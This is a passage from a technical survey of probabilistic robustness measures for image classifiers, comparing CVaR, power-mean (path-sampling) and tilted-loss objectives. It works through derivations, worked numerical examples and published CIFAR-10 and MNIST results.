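We can see why this works by raising $\alpha$ by a small amount $h$. The first term grows by $h$. The excess shrinks by $h$ for every perturbation whose loss is above $\alpha$, so the second term falls by $h\,\mathbb{P}[L>\alpha]/\rho$. The slope is therefore $1-\mathbb{P}[L>\alpha]/\rho$. Raising $\alpha$ lowers the total while more than a share $\rho$ of the losses exceed it, and increases the total once less than that share do. The smallest minimizer is therefore the smallest $\alpha$ that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$, which is the definition of the quantile loss.

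For the four-value profile, a few thresholds give:

| Threshold $\alpha$ | Expression at $\rho=0.01$ | Expression at $\rho=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |

At $\rho=0.01$ the expression is flat from 1 to 5, because exactly 1% of perturbations have losses above any threshold from 1 up to just below 5. The endpoints, 1 and 5, are the two values of the quantile under the strict and non-strict definitions in the last section. CVaR is 6.5 under either definition.

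Any other threshold gives an upper bound on CVaR. For non-negative losses, setting $\alpha=0$ gives the mean loss divided by $\rho$, so CVaR is at most $1/\rho$ times the average-case risk.

### Blocks of equal losses

If the losses have a continuous distribution, CVaR is $\mathbb{E}[L\mid L\ge q_\rho]$, where $q_\rho$ is the loss at the quantile threshold. Continuous noise does not guarantee a continuous loss distribution. The 0-1 loss takes only two values whatever the noise, so a set of perturbations with positive probability can have a loss of exactly $q_\rho$.

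The four-value profile at $\rho=0.05$ is such a case. The quantile loss is 1, and 9% of perturbations have exactly that loss, but only 4% fit into the worst 5%. Averaging all losses of at least 1 gives 1.55, which is too low because it covers the worst 10%. Averaging only the losses above 1 gives 6.5, which is too high because it covers the worst 1%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, split the block and count only the part that fits:

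$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[L\,\mathbf 1\{L>q_\rho\}\big]+\big(\rho-\mathbb{P}[L>q_\rho]\big)\,q_\rho}{\rho}.$$

This gives $(0.020+0.045+0.040)/0.05=2.1$, the minimum in the table. The minimisation formula does the splitting automatically, since substituting $\alpha=q_\rho$ into it produces the same expression.

When the list of outcomes is finite, the worst share may include only part of one outcome. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, average the worst $5/12$ of six equally likely losses, which is two and a half losses. The two highest losses get a weight of $2/5$ each, and the third highest gets $1/5$.

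Splitting also makes CVaR continuous. The quantile loss jumped when the probability of the loss of 5 rose slightly, but CVaR at $\rho=0.01$ stays at 6.5 because the extra perturbations fall outside the worst 1%. If that probability falls from 0.0090 to 0.0089 instead, CVaR drops only to 6.46.

### What convexity helps with

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters $\theta$ for every perturbation, the expression inside the minimum is convex in $\theta$ and $\alpha$ together, and minimising it over $\alpha$ leaves a convex function of $\theta$. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 paper concludes that, in practice, one can minimise over $\theta$ and $\alpha$ at once without handling the quantile directly.

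In the three-perturbation example from the last section, the losses are $3\theta$, $3(1-\theta)$ and 0. At $\rho=\tfrac13$, the quantile loss has a separate minimum at each end. CVaR, by contrast, is the mean of the worst third, which here is the single highest loss, $\max\{3\theta,3(1-\theta)\}$. It is convex, so gradient descent finds its minimum at $\theta=\tfrac12$ from any start.

But $\theta=\tfrac12$ is also where the quantile loss is highest. A low CVaR guarantees a low quantile loss, since the mean of the worst share cannot be less than the threshold where that share begins. Still, the model with the lowest CVaR may not have a nearly optimal quantile loss. In the example, minimizing the quantile loss allows a loss of 3 on one perturbation, while minimizing CVaR does not. CVaR is easier to minimize and probably gives the better model for many applications, but it is a different objective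 from the quantile loss.

Deep networks lose most of this advantage because their loss is not convex in the weights. Robey and colleagues note that the problem is still convex in $\alpha$ for a fixed network. This is an improvement over adversarial training, where even the inner problem has many local maxima. However, each training example needs its own threshold because the aggregation takes place separately for each example, whereas a portfolio problem has only one threshold.

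### In what sense CVaR is the tightest bound

Robey and colleagues call CVaR the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile loss, citing *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006). The result in that paper is about a particular family of bounds.

Nemirovski and Shapiro start from the requirement that the loss exceed some bound $u$ with probability at most $\rho$. Counting violations means using a function of $Z=L-u$ that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, which makes the requirement hard to optimise. They replace it with a convex function $\psi$ that is non-negative, never decreases, equals 1 at zero and is larger beyond. For any scale $t>0$, $\psi(Z/t)$ is at least 1 whenever there is a violation, so

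$$\mathbb{P}[Z>0]\le\mathbb{E}[\psi(Z/t)].$$

If the right-hand side is at most $\rho$ for some $t$, the requirement holds.

A smaller $\psi$ overstates the probability less. Every convex function lies on or above its tangents, so each permitted $\psi$ lies on or above $(1+az)_+$ for some slope $a$, and changing the scale $t$ makes the slope irrelevant. The best choice is therefore $\psi(z)=(1+z)_+$, which turns the condition into $\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L)\le u$. An exponential $\psi$ gives a looser bound, which leads to the entropic value at risk and can be easier to compute.

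*Expected Shortfall and Beyond* reports that CVaR is the smallest coherent, law-invariant risk measure that never falls below the quantile. A law-invariant measure depends only on the distribution of the losses. A coherent measure never decreases when losses increase, scales and shifts along with them, and never assigns a sum of two losses more risk than the sum of their separate risks.

Neither result rules out a closer bound that is convex in the model's parameters. In the example with three perturbations, the constant 1.5 is a convex function of $\theta$. It is never below the quantile loss, and it is lower than CVaR everywhere except at $\theta=\tfrac12$. (It would be useless for training, since it does not depend on the model.)

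Robey and colleagues also state in their proposition that the quantile loss and CVaR are equal at $\rho=0$ and $\rho=1$. This is true at $\rho=0$ if we read CVaR as a limit, because both are then the essential supremum. It is false at $\rho=1$, where their quantile loss is the smallest loss (0.1 in the four-value profile) and CVaR is the mean (0.245), so the two are equal only if the loss is constant. Their convention of training on the average case at $\rho=1$ does not make the proposition correct.

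Between the endpoints, CVaR can equal the quantile or exceed it by any amount, as the example with a loss of 2,000 showed. The gap is small for normally distributed losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that both quantities are then the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and at $\rho=0.01$ the multiples are 2.33 for the quantile and 2.67 for CVaR. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10-sized inputs, averaging the tail therefore brings random noise only slightly closer to an attack. The worst 1% of random perturbations move the input toward the boundary by 4.8% of $\epsilon$ on average, compared with 4.2% at the quantile and 100% for an attacker.

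### The training algorithm

Robey and colleagues turn the formula into a training method, probabilistically robust learning. For each batch of $B$ examples it works as follows:

1. Draw $M$ perturbations of each example $x_j$ from $\mathfrak r$ and compute their losses.
2. Find the share of these losses that are at least $\alpha_j$, the threshold for that example, and update $\alpha_j\leftarrow\alpha_j-\eta_\alpha\big(1-\text{share}/\rho\big)$.
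3. Repeat both steps $T$ times, with fresh draws each time.
4. Compute the gradient for the network's weights,
$$g=\frac{1}{\rho MB}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\big(\ell(f_\theta(x_j+\delta_k),y_j)-\alpha_j\big)_+,$$
and take a step of size $\eta$ against it.

The second step is gradient descent on $\alpha_j$, using the slope derived above. If more than a share $\rho$ of the losses reach the threshold, the threshold rises. Otherwise it falls or stays the same. In the last step, a loss below $\alpha_j$ contributes nothing to the gradient, because its positive part is zero and stays zero under a small change in the weights. A loss above $\alpha_j$ contributes its ordinary gradient, multiplied by $1/(\rho MB)$. This step treats $\alpha_j$ as a constant, which is correct if $\alpha_j$ is at the minimum, where small changes in it have no first-order effect.

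They tried 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 for both $M$ and $T$. More draws gave more robustness, so they used $M=20$ throughout. They chose $T$ by cross-validation and saw little benefit beyond 10. The threshold's step size $\eta_\alpha$ was always 1.

### How few draws carry a gradient

With $\alpha_j$ at the quantile loss and no ties, an average of $\rho M$ draws lie above it. For $M=20$ and $\rho=0.1$, that is two draws. The other 18 help to locate the threshold but do not directly affect the weights, and in 12% of cases no draw lies above the threshold. At $\rho=0.01$ the average is 0.2, so an example has no influence on the update 82% of the time. When a draw lands in the tail, its gradient is multiplied by five.

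These cases average out correctly, but the result is noisy. If the gradients in the tail are all about equal to some vector, the variance of the estimate for one example, relative to the squared length of that vector, is

$$\frac{1-\rho}{\rho M}.$$

For $M=20$ this is 0.45 at $\rho=0.1$ and 4.95 at $\rho=0.01$. Averaging over a batch reduces both by a factor of $B$. To keep the noise the same, $M$ has to grow roughly as $1/\rho$, to about 200 draws at $\rho=0.01$.

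The amount of computation depends mostly on $T$. The published settings, $T=10$ and $M=20$, take 200 forward passes per example before each update, plus a backward pass through about two of the draws if $\rho=0.1$. Ten-step PGD, the baseline on CIFAR-10, takes about 11 forward and 11 backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so this is equivalent to about 33 forward passes. By this count, the method takes less computation than adversarial training only when $T$ is very small, though Robey and colleagues describe it as taking considerably less. Its draws can run in parallel, however, unlike the steps of PGD.

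The repeated updates also seem avoidable. Sorting the 20 losses gives the exact minimiser for that sample. With $\rho=0.1$, any threshold between the second- and third-highest losses is a minimiser, and the sampled CVaR is the mean of the top two. Fresh draws could estimate the true quantile more accurately than a single set of 20, but only if the steps are small enough to average over the draws.

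### Why sampled CVaR is too low

The formula's exact minimum on a finite sample cannot exceed the largest loss drawn. Setting $\alpha$ to that loss makes every excess zero, so the expression equals the largest loss, and the minimum can be no higher. When $\rho M\le1$, the minimum equals the largest loss. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove more generally that, for any finite list of outcomes, CVaR becomes the maximum once the tail fraction is small enough.

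With 20 draws, $\rho=0.05$ and $\rho=0.01$ give the same sampled objective, the highest of the 20 losses. For the four-value profile, its expected value is 1.9, while the true CVaR at $\rho=0.01$ is 6.5. The sample contains the loss of 20 only about 2% of the time. At $\rho=0.1$ the bias is much smaller, since the sampled objective has an expected value of 1.32 and the true CVaR is 1.55.

Holding $\alpha$ fixed while drawing new losses removes the bias but adds a lot of variance. For example, $\alpha=1$ is a correct threshold at $\rho=0.01$. If one of the 20 draws has a loss of 20 and the others are at most 1, the estimate is $1+19/0.2=96$, far more than any loss in the sample. Over many samples the estimates average 6.5, but their standard deviation is about 16. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the true value would take roughly 12,000 draws rather than 20.

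Sarykalin and colleagues make the same point about financial data, where quantile estimates are more stable than CVaR estimates. They recommend CVaR when the extreme losses are well estimated, and warn that otherwise it can do worse than the quantile on new data. With synthetic noise, one can always draw more samples, but a poorly chosen perturbation distribution causes the same problem.

### Very small and very large ρ

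Robey and colleagues report that training was unstable at small $\rho$. The threshold's update rule suggests a reason. With $M=20$, $\rho=0.01$ and a step size of 1, each update changes the threshold $\alpha_j$ by $5k-1$, where $k$ is the number of losses that reach it, so it falls by 1 when none do. An untrained classifier with ten classes has a cross-entropy of around 2.3 on every perturbation. If $\alpha_j$ starts below that, all 20 losses reach it and the first update raises it by 99. Nine more updates lower it by only 9, so every loss is still below the threshold and the gradient is zero.

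A smaller step for $\alpha_j$ would prevent this. When $\rho$ is small, Rockafellar and Uryasev suggest minimising $\rho$ times the expression, which has the same minimiser. The threshold would then change by the share of losses above it minus $\rho$, which is always less than 1.

The candidates for $\rho$ in the cross-validation were 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Robey and colleagues remark that $\rho$ can exceed one in practice, but the formula then no longer defines CVaR. Its slope in $\alpha$ is at least $1-1/\rho$, which is now positive, so the expression has no minimum and keeps decreasing as $\alpha$ falls. Once $\alpha_j$ is below every loss, all 20 draws contribute to the gradient, and $g$ is the ordinary average-case gradient divided by $\rho$. Training with $\rho=2$ then amounts to noise augmentation with 20 draws per image and half the learning rate.

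This matters for interpreting their results, because larger values of $\rho$ tended to give higher ProbAcc. They call this perhaps surprising and suspect that the instability at small $\rho$ is the cause. They do not report which $\rho$ they selected for each dataset. Where it was above one, any improvement over ordinary noise augmentation came from something other than the emphasis on the tail, such as the larger number of draws.

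### Finding the tail more efficiently

The later training methods that *PRBench* lists replace CVaR rather than improve how it is sampled. One minimises the entropic value at risk. Another, AT-PR, runs PGD from several starting points to look for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors, then trains on that example. Because it searches for the region with gradients, it does not rely on a random sample landing there.

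Importance sampling would keep CVaR as the objective. The sampler of Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir from the first section uses it to estimate the mean loss, oversampling high losses and weighting them down. Such a sampler could be more useful for CVaR, because more of the draws would lie above the threshold and carry a gradient, while the weights would keep the tail fraction at $\rho$. But drawing from a density that depends on the loss usually takes gradient steps on the input, which brings back some of the computation of adversarial training.

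## Power means: raising the loss to a power before averaging

CVaR averages the losses in the worst share $\rho$ and drops the rest. A power mean has no cutoff. It raises every loss to a power $q$ before averaging, so that high losses count for more, and then takes the $q$-th root to return to the original scale:

$$\|L\|_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak r}\big[L(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q},\qquad q\ge1.$$

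Rice and colleagues proposed this family in 2021 to measure robustness between the average case and the worst case. Its members are the $L^q$ norms of the loss. The choice of $q$ is independent of the norm that defines the perturbation set, so any $q$ can be used with a box, a ball or any other set.

At $q=1$ the norm is the mean, since losses are non-negative. It never falls as $q$ grows, and it approaches the essential supremum. For the four-value profile:

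| Power $q$ | Power mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 18.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |

Rice and colleagues take the root for each example before averaging over examples. Without the root, at $q=10$, an image with a loss of 2 on every perturbation would count 1,024 times as much as one with a loss of 1.

Like CVaR, the norm preserves convexity. In the example with three perturbations and losses of $3\theta$, $3(1-\theta)$ and 0, the norm has a single minimum at $\theta=\tfrac12$ for every $q$ above 1, where the mean was flat and the quantile loss had a peak.

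### How large q has to be

For a spike of height $H$ and probability $p$, the norm is $p^{1/q}H$. It reaches half of $H$ when $q=\log_2(1/p)$, which is about 10 for a region of probability one in a thousand and about 30 for one in a billion. Because this $q$ grows only logarithmically in $1/p$, a moderate $q$ brings the norm to half of $H$ even for very rare regions.

In high dimensions, the probabilities are so small that their logarithms are large in magnitude. The smaller box from the first section, whose sides are half as long as those of the CIFAR-10 perturbation box, has probability $2^{-3072}$. A spike of height $H$ on that box contributes $H/2$ only at $q=3{,}072$. At $q=1{,}000$ the norm is 12% of $H$, and at $q=100$ it is less than a billionth of $H$.

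A smoother loss gives a similar result. Suppose the loss is $|w\cdot\delta|$, the distance that a perturbation $\delta$ moves the input along a fixed direction $w$, and perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\epsilon$ in 3,072 dimensions. The highest possible loss is $\epsilon$.

| Power $q$ | Power mean, as a share of the highest loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 11% |
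| 1,000 | 32% |
| 3,072 | 50% |

In both cases, the norm gets halfway to the worst case when $q$ equals the number of input dimensions. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, a power of 1,000 is still well short of adversarial training. With only five adjustable parameters, the same power would make the norm practically equal to the maximum.

### Why q is not a tolerance

Under the 0-1 loss, the norm is the error probability raised to the power $1/q$. For the three images with error rates of 0.5%, 2% and 60%, the values at $q=10$ are 0.59, 0.68 and 0.95. The norm is positive for any error rate above zero, so no choice of $q$ makes a small error rate count as a pass. Raising $q$ instead moves the values for small error rates closer to those for large ones.

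With other losses, the share of perturbations that largely determines the norm depends on the loss values. In the four-value profile at $q=10$, the 0.1% of perturbations with a loss of 20 determine almost all of the norm. If their loss were 6 instead, they would contribute less to $\mathbb{E}[L^q]$ than the 0.9% with a loss of 5, and the norm would be 3.3. The same $q$ can therefore correspond to different tail fractions for two images, or for one image at two stages of training.

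Robey and colleagues make this objection when they write that there is no clear relationship between $q$ and the robustness of the resulting model. There is a relationship, but it is one-sided. The mean over the worst share $\rho$ is at most the power mean over that share, which gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L)\le\rho^{-1/q}\,\|L\|_q.$$

A low norm thus guarantees a low CVaR, and hence a low quantile loss. For the four-value profile at $\rho=0.01$, the bound is 24.5 at $q=1$, 8.5 at $q=2$ and 15.9 at $q=10$, while the true CVaR is 6.5. The $q$ that gives the tightest bound depends on the loss distribution, so someone who wants to tolerate 1% of perturbations cannot choose it from that percentage alone.

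### Why random sampling gives too low an answer

The obvious way to estimate the power mean is to draw $n$ random perturbations and compute the power mean of their losses. Like sampled CVaR, this estimate cannot exceed the highest loss drawn. The average of the $q$-th powers is unbiased, but taking the root afterwards biases the estimate downwards because the root is concave.

With 20 draws from the four-value profile, the estimate at $q=100$ averages about 1.9, while the true norm is 18.7. Using 2,000 draws raises the average to about 17, because the worst region has a probability of 0.001. No feasible number of draws helps when that probability is $10^{-194}$, as it was for the linear classifier.

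For large $q$, the sampled norm is close to the sample maximum. If the highest loss among 500 draws is 5, the estimate at $q=1{,}000$ lies between 4.97 and 5. Raising $q$ from 100 to 1,000 therefore changes the estimate very little.

### Path sampling

Rice and colleagues instead treat the integral as a normalising constant, the number you divide a positive function by to make it integrate to 1. They estimate it with an established method called path sampling in statistics and thermodynamic integration in physics.

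Let $\mu(\delta)$ be the density of the perturbation distribution. For each exponent $t$ between 0 and $q$, define

$$z(t)=\int L(\delta)^t\mu(\delta)\,d\delta,\qquad p_t(\delta)=\frac{L(\delta)^t\mu(\delta)}{z(t)}.$$

At $t=0$, $p_t$ is the original perturbation distribution and $z(0)=1$. As $t$ rises, $p_t$ puts more probability on perturbations with high loss. The norm we want is $z(q)^{1/q}$.

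Computing $z(q)$ directly is as hard as before, but the rate at which its logarithm changes is an ordinary average. Since the derivative of $L^t$ with respect to $t$ is $L^t\log L$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log z(t)=\frac{\int L(\delta)^t\log L(\delta)\,\mu(\delta)\,d\delta}{z(t)}=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}[\log L(\delta)].$$

Integrating from 0 to $q$ and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\log\|L\|_q=\frac1q\int_0^q\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}[\log L(\delta)]\,dt.$$

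The right-hand side is the average log loss when we first pick $t$ uniformly between 0 and $q$ and then draw a perturbation from $p_t$. To estimate it, Rice and colleagues take $n$ evenly spaced exponents from 0 to $q$, draw one perturbation $\delta_i$ at each, and average the log losses. Exponentiating turns this into the geometric mean:

$$\widehat{\|L\|}_q=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^nL(\delta_i)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

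The power $q$ has disappeared from the formula. It now affects only where the samples come from.

For the four-value profile with $q=10$, the geometric mean of the loss under $p_t$ is 0.13 at $t=0$, 0.74 at $t=1$, 8.4 at $t=2$, 19.8 at $t=5$ and 20.0 at $t=10$. Averaging its logarithm over all $t$ from 0 to 10 and exponentiating gives 10.0, the correct norm. Using only the eleven whole-number exponents gives about 8.4, even if we replace each random draw by its exact average, because the geometric mean changes so fast near $t=0$ that the low values there get too much weight.

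The spacing of the exponents could therefore matter. With $q=1{,}000$ and 50 evenly spaced exponents, the second is about 20. *Adaptive Path Sampling in Metastable Posterior Distributions* (Yao, Cademartori and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for statistical modelling that repeatedly reduces the gaps between the starting distribution and the target. A similar method might improve on the even spacing used here.

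The method also needs a loss that is never zero. Under the 0-1 loss, one correctly classified draw at $t=0$ makes the whole product zero. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because it is positive unless the classifier is perfectly certain. A very small loss at the start can still lower the geometric mean, however.

### Drawing samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo can draw from $p_t$ without knowing $z(t)$. It moves a sample in random steps and accepts or rejects each move so that, in the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability. Rice and colleagues start the chain for each exponent from the sample they drew at the previous exponent.

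When the loss is differentiable, they use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle at position $\delta$ with a random initial momentum $v$. For a uniform perturbation distribution, each "leapfrog" step consists of three updates:

$$v\leftarrow v+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,t\,\nabla_\delta\log L(\delta),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\delta+\tfrac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}v,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,t\,\nabla_\delta\log L(\delta).$$

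Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the initial momentum. If a coordinate leaves the box, the method mirrors it back inside and reverses that coordinate's momentum. After several steps, the method compares the total energy, $-t\log L(\delta)+\|v\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, with its starting value. If the energy rose by $a>0$, the method accepts the new position with probability $e^{-a}$. Otherwise it accepts the new position.

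At $t=0$ the gradient has no effect and the particle moves at random. As $t$ grows, the gradient pushes it more strongly towards high loss, much like PGD with noise. But PGD searches for the highest loss it can reach, while the chain should visit a region in proportion to both its volume and $L^t$. It should therefore rarely visit a tall peak with almost no volume until $t$ is large.

### Estimates for three kinds of model

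In their 2021 experiments, Rice and colleagues compared the two estimators on models trained on clean images, with noise augmentation, or with PGD. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were uniform in a box with $\epsilon=0.03$. Monte Carlo used 500 draws per image. Path sampling used 50 exponents with 10 leapfrog steps each, also 500 steps in total, but it requires more computation because each step needs a gradient. For the adversarial loss, they ran 50 steps of PGD from 10 starting points.

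All columns in this table come from path sampling except the last two:

| CIFAR-10 model | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | $q=1{,}000$, Monte Carlo | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 1.216 | 18.142 |
| Noise augmentation | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 0.756 | 14.240 |
| PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 0.761 | 1.411 |

The PGD-trained model has the highest mean loss of the three, but its norm is below the standard model's by the time $q$ reaches 10 and below the noise-trained model's by the time $q$ reaches 100. Its loss hardly varies over random perturbations, so its norm barely rises with $q$. Comparing only the average and the worst case would show that the ranking reverses, but not the values of $q$ at which it changes.

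At $q=1{,}000$, Monte Carlo wrongly ranks the noise-trained model slightly ahead of the PGD-trained one. Its estimates are 0.756 and 0.761, while path sampling gives 3.140 and 0.796. For the standard model, the Monte Carlo estimate rises only from 1.153 at $q=100$ to 1.216 at $q=1{,}000$, as we would expect if both figures mainly reflect the highest of 500 random losses.

The gap between 4.991 and 18.142 need not be an estimation error, because the exact norm at $q=1{,}000$ in the linear example above was also only about a third of the maximum.

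Rice and colleagues treat a higher estimate as more accurate. This makes sense as a criticism of Monte Carlo, whose expected value never exceeds the true norm, but it does not show how accurate path sampling is. A few of their results suggest that path sampling can also be too low. For a PGD-trained model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, path sampling gave an estimate of 0.048 at $q=10$, while Monte Carlo gave 0.051. The difference is small, but widely spaced exponents or a chain that lags behind its target would produce a difference in this direction.

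### Flips, rotations and crops

The estimator also works when the loss is not differentiable in the perturbation. Rice and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 images flipped horizontally, rotated by up to 10 degrees, rescaled by a factor of 0.9 to 1.1, and cropped by up to 4 pixels in each direction. They replaced Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with random-walk Metropolis sampling, which proposes a random change to the transformation and accepts or rejects it without using gradients. They evaluated the first 1,000 test images and averaged the results over three runs.

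| Model and estimator | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Monte Carlo | 0.450 | 2.268 | 3.687 | 3.865 | 5.625 |
| Standard, path sampling | 0.444 | 2.450 | 4.636 | 4.889 | 5.625 |
| Trained on random transformations, Monte Carlo | 0.191 | 0.800 | 1.246 | 1.300 | 2.021 |
| Trained on random transformations, path sampling | 0.186 | 0.879 | 1.615 | 1.711 | 2.021 |

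For the standard model at $q=1{,}000$, Monte Carlo reaches 69% of the highest loss found for transformations, compared with 7% of the adversarial loss for pixel perturbations. Path sampling reaches 87% for transformations and 28% for pixel perturbations. Each transformation has only a few parameters, so random draws cover the possible transformations far better than they cover the 3,072-dimensional box of pixel perturbations.

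However, the comparison gives path sampling an advantage. Both estimators averaged 500 losses, but path sampling took 20 Metropolis steps at each exponent and kept only the last, so it tried about 10,000 transformations per image. Monte Carlo with 10,000 draws would probably have closed part of the gap. The highest loss also comes from the Metropolis runs, so it may be lower than the true worst case.

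### Training on the norm

For training on MNIST, Rice and colleagues gave both estimators a similar budget, with 50 random draws for Monte Carlo and 25 exponents with two leapfrog steps each for path sampling. The table gives the resulting losses for a box with $\epsilon=0.3$. The estimates for $q=10$ and above come from path sampling with a larger budget of 100 exponents and 20 leapfrog steps.

| Training method on MNIST | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Adversarial loss |
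|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.043 | 0.160 | 1.420 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
| Noise augmentation | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.692 | 2.133 | 7.363 |
| Monte Carlo, $q=10$ | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.412 | 1.336 | 3.722 |
| Monte Carlo, $q=100$ | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.388 | 1.261 | 3.492 |
| Monte Carlo, $q=1{,}000$ | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.390 | 1.268 | 3.488 |
| Path sampling, $q=10$ | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.467 | 1.307 | 5.012 |
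| Path sampling, $q=100$ | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.304 | 0.816 | 2.613 |
| Path sampling, $q=1{,}000$ | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.684 | 1.646 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.270 |

Monte Carlo training gives nearly the same model at $q=100$ and $q=1{,}000$, because both objectives in effect train on the worst of 50 random draws. Even this crude method results in roughly half the adversarial loss of noise augmentation. Path sampling is meant to help at large $q$, and it does better than Monte Carlo there but worse on most measures at $q=10$.

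The path-sampling model for $q=1{,}000$ also has the lowest mean loss in the table. But its norm at $q=1{,}000$, which it was meant to minimise, is 0.684, much worse than the PGD-trained model's 0.187. It beats the PGD-trained model only at $q=1$ and, narrowly, at $q=10$. For low loss at $q=1{,}000$, these results therefore favour ordinary adversarial training, which uses a similar number of steps per image.

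One possible reason is the small number of samples. Another is the gradient. Writing $\theta$ for the network's weights, we can differentiate the norm itself:

$$\nabla_\theta\|L\|_q=\|L\|_q\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_q}\big[\nabla_\theta\log L(\delta)\big].$$

The expectation includes only samples from the final distribution $p_q$. If we instead differentiate the geometric mean while holding the samples fixed, we average over every exponent from 0 to $q$. Many of those samples come from distributions that put much less weight on high losses, so the result is the gradient of a milder objective. The whole path is useful for estimating the size of the norm, but it would be better to estimate the update direction using only samples from the end of the path.

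Rice and colleagues also tried training on CIFAR-10 but found it difficult because a reasonable estimate of the norm takes so many samples. Their evaluation setting of 50 exponents and 10 leapfrog steps would need about 500 gradient computations per image before each weight update, compared with 10 for ten-step PGD. Each pass through the 50,000 training images would then take 25 million gradient computations instead of half a million. The steps also have to run one after another, and the step size and momentum variance need careful tuning. Rice and colleagues left open how best to estimate the norm during training.

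### Later comparisons

Robey and colleagues also think the norm can't be computed efficiently in training, though they did train a version of the method, N-HMC, as a baseline. They chose $q$ from 10, 100 and 1,000 by cross-validation.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) examines whether its own measure, the lowest probability of a correct answer over a set of possible perturbation distributions, is equivalent to the norm at some value of $q$. For a ResNet18, a common image network, it reports the norm divided by the standard loss. As $q$ rises from 1 to 1,000, this ratio rises from 0.18 to 0.91 on CIFAR-10, from 0.36 to 0.98 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.63 to 1.04 on TinyImageNet. The new measure is 0.76, 0.59 and 0.53 on the same datasets.

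These numbers are inconclusive because a higher norm means a worse model, while a higher probability of a correct answer means a better one. The comparison's conceptual argument is stronger. Changing $q$ changes how much rare high losses count under one fixed perturbation distribution, whereas the newer measure allows for uncertainty about the distribution.

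## Exponential weighting: tilted losses and entropic value at risk

A power mean weights losses by their ratios. The tilted loss weights them by their differences, because it exponentiates each loss before averaging and then takes the logarithm to return to the original scale:

$$T_t(L)=\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak r}\big[e^{tL(\delta)}\big],\qquad t>0.$$

The formula is much older than its use in robust learning. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) links it to the entropic risk that Howard and Matheson studied in 1972. Optimisation researchers call it log-sum-exp and use it as a smooth substitute for the maximum.

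The tilted loss is also the logarithm of the power mean of $e^L$ with exponent $t$, so it never falls as $t$ grows. With cross-entropy, $e^L$ is one divided by the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Suppose this probability is 0.9 on half of the perturbations and 0.01 on the other half. The mean loss then equals the loss at a constant probability of 0.095 (the geometric mean), while the tilted loss at $t=1$ equals the loss at a constant probability of 0.020 (the harmonic mean).

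### From the mean to the essential supremum

For small $t$, we can expand the exponential and then the logarithm, which gives

$$T_t(L)\approx\mathbb{E}[L]+\frac t2\operatorname{Var}(L).$$

The tilted loss therefore approaches the mean as $t$ goes to zero, and a slight tilt adds a penalty on the variance.

For large $t$, let $L_{\max}$ be the essential supremum. The average of $e^{tL}$ cannot exceed $e^{tL_{\max}}$, so $T_t(L)\le L_{\max}$. Now take any $u$ below $L_{\max}$. The loss exceeds $u$ with some positive probability $p_u$, so the average is at least $p_ue^{tu}$ and

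$$T_t(L)\ge u-\frac{\log(1/p_u)}{t}.$$

The last term vanishes as $t$ grows. Since $u$ can be as close to $L_{\max}$ as we like, the limit is $L_{\max}$.

Differentiating with respect to the network's weights $\theta$ gives an average of the ordinary loss gradients, weighted in proportion to $e^{tL}$:

$$\nabla_\theta T_t(L)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL(\delta)}\,\nabla_\theta L(\delta)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL(\delta)}\big]}.$$

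For the four-value profile:

| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss | Gradient weight on the loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 0.245 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 95% |
| 1 | 13.1 | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 19.3 | over 99.99% |

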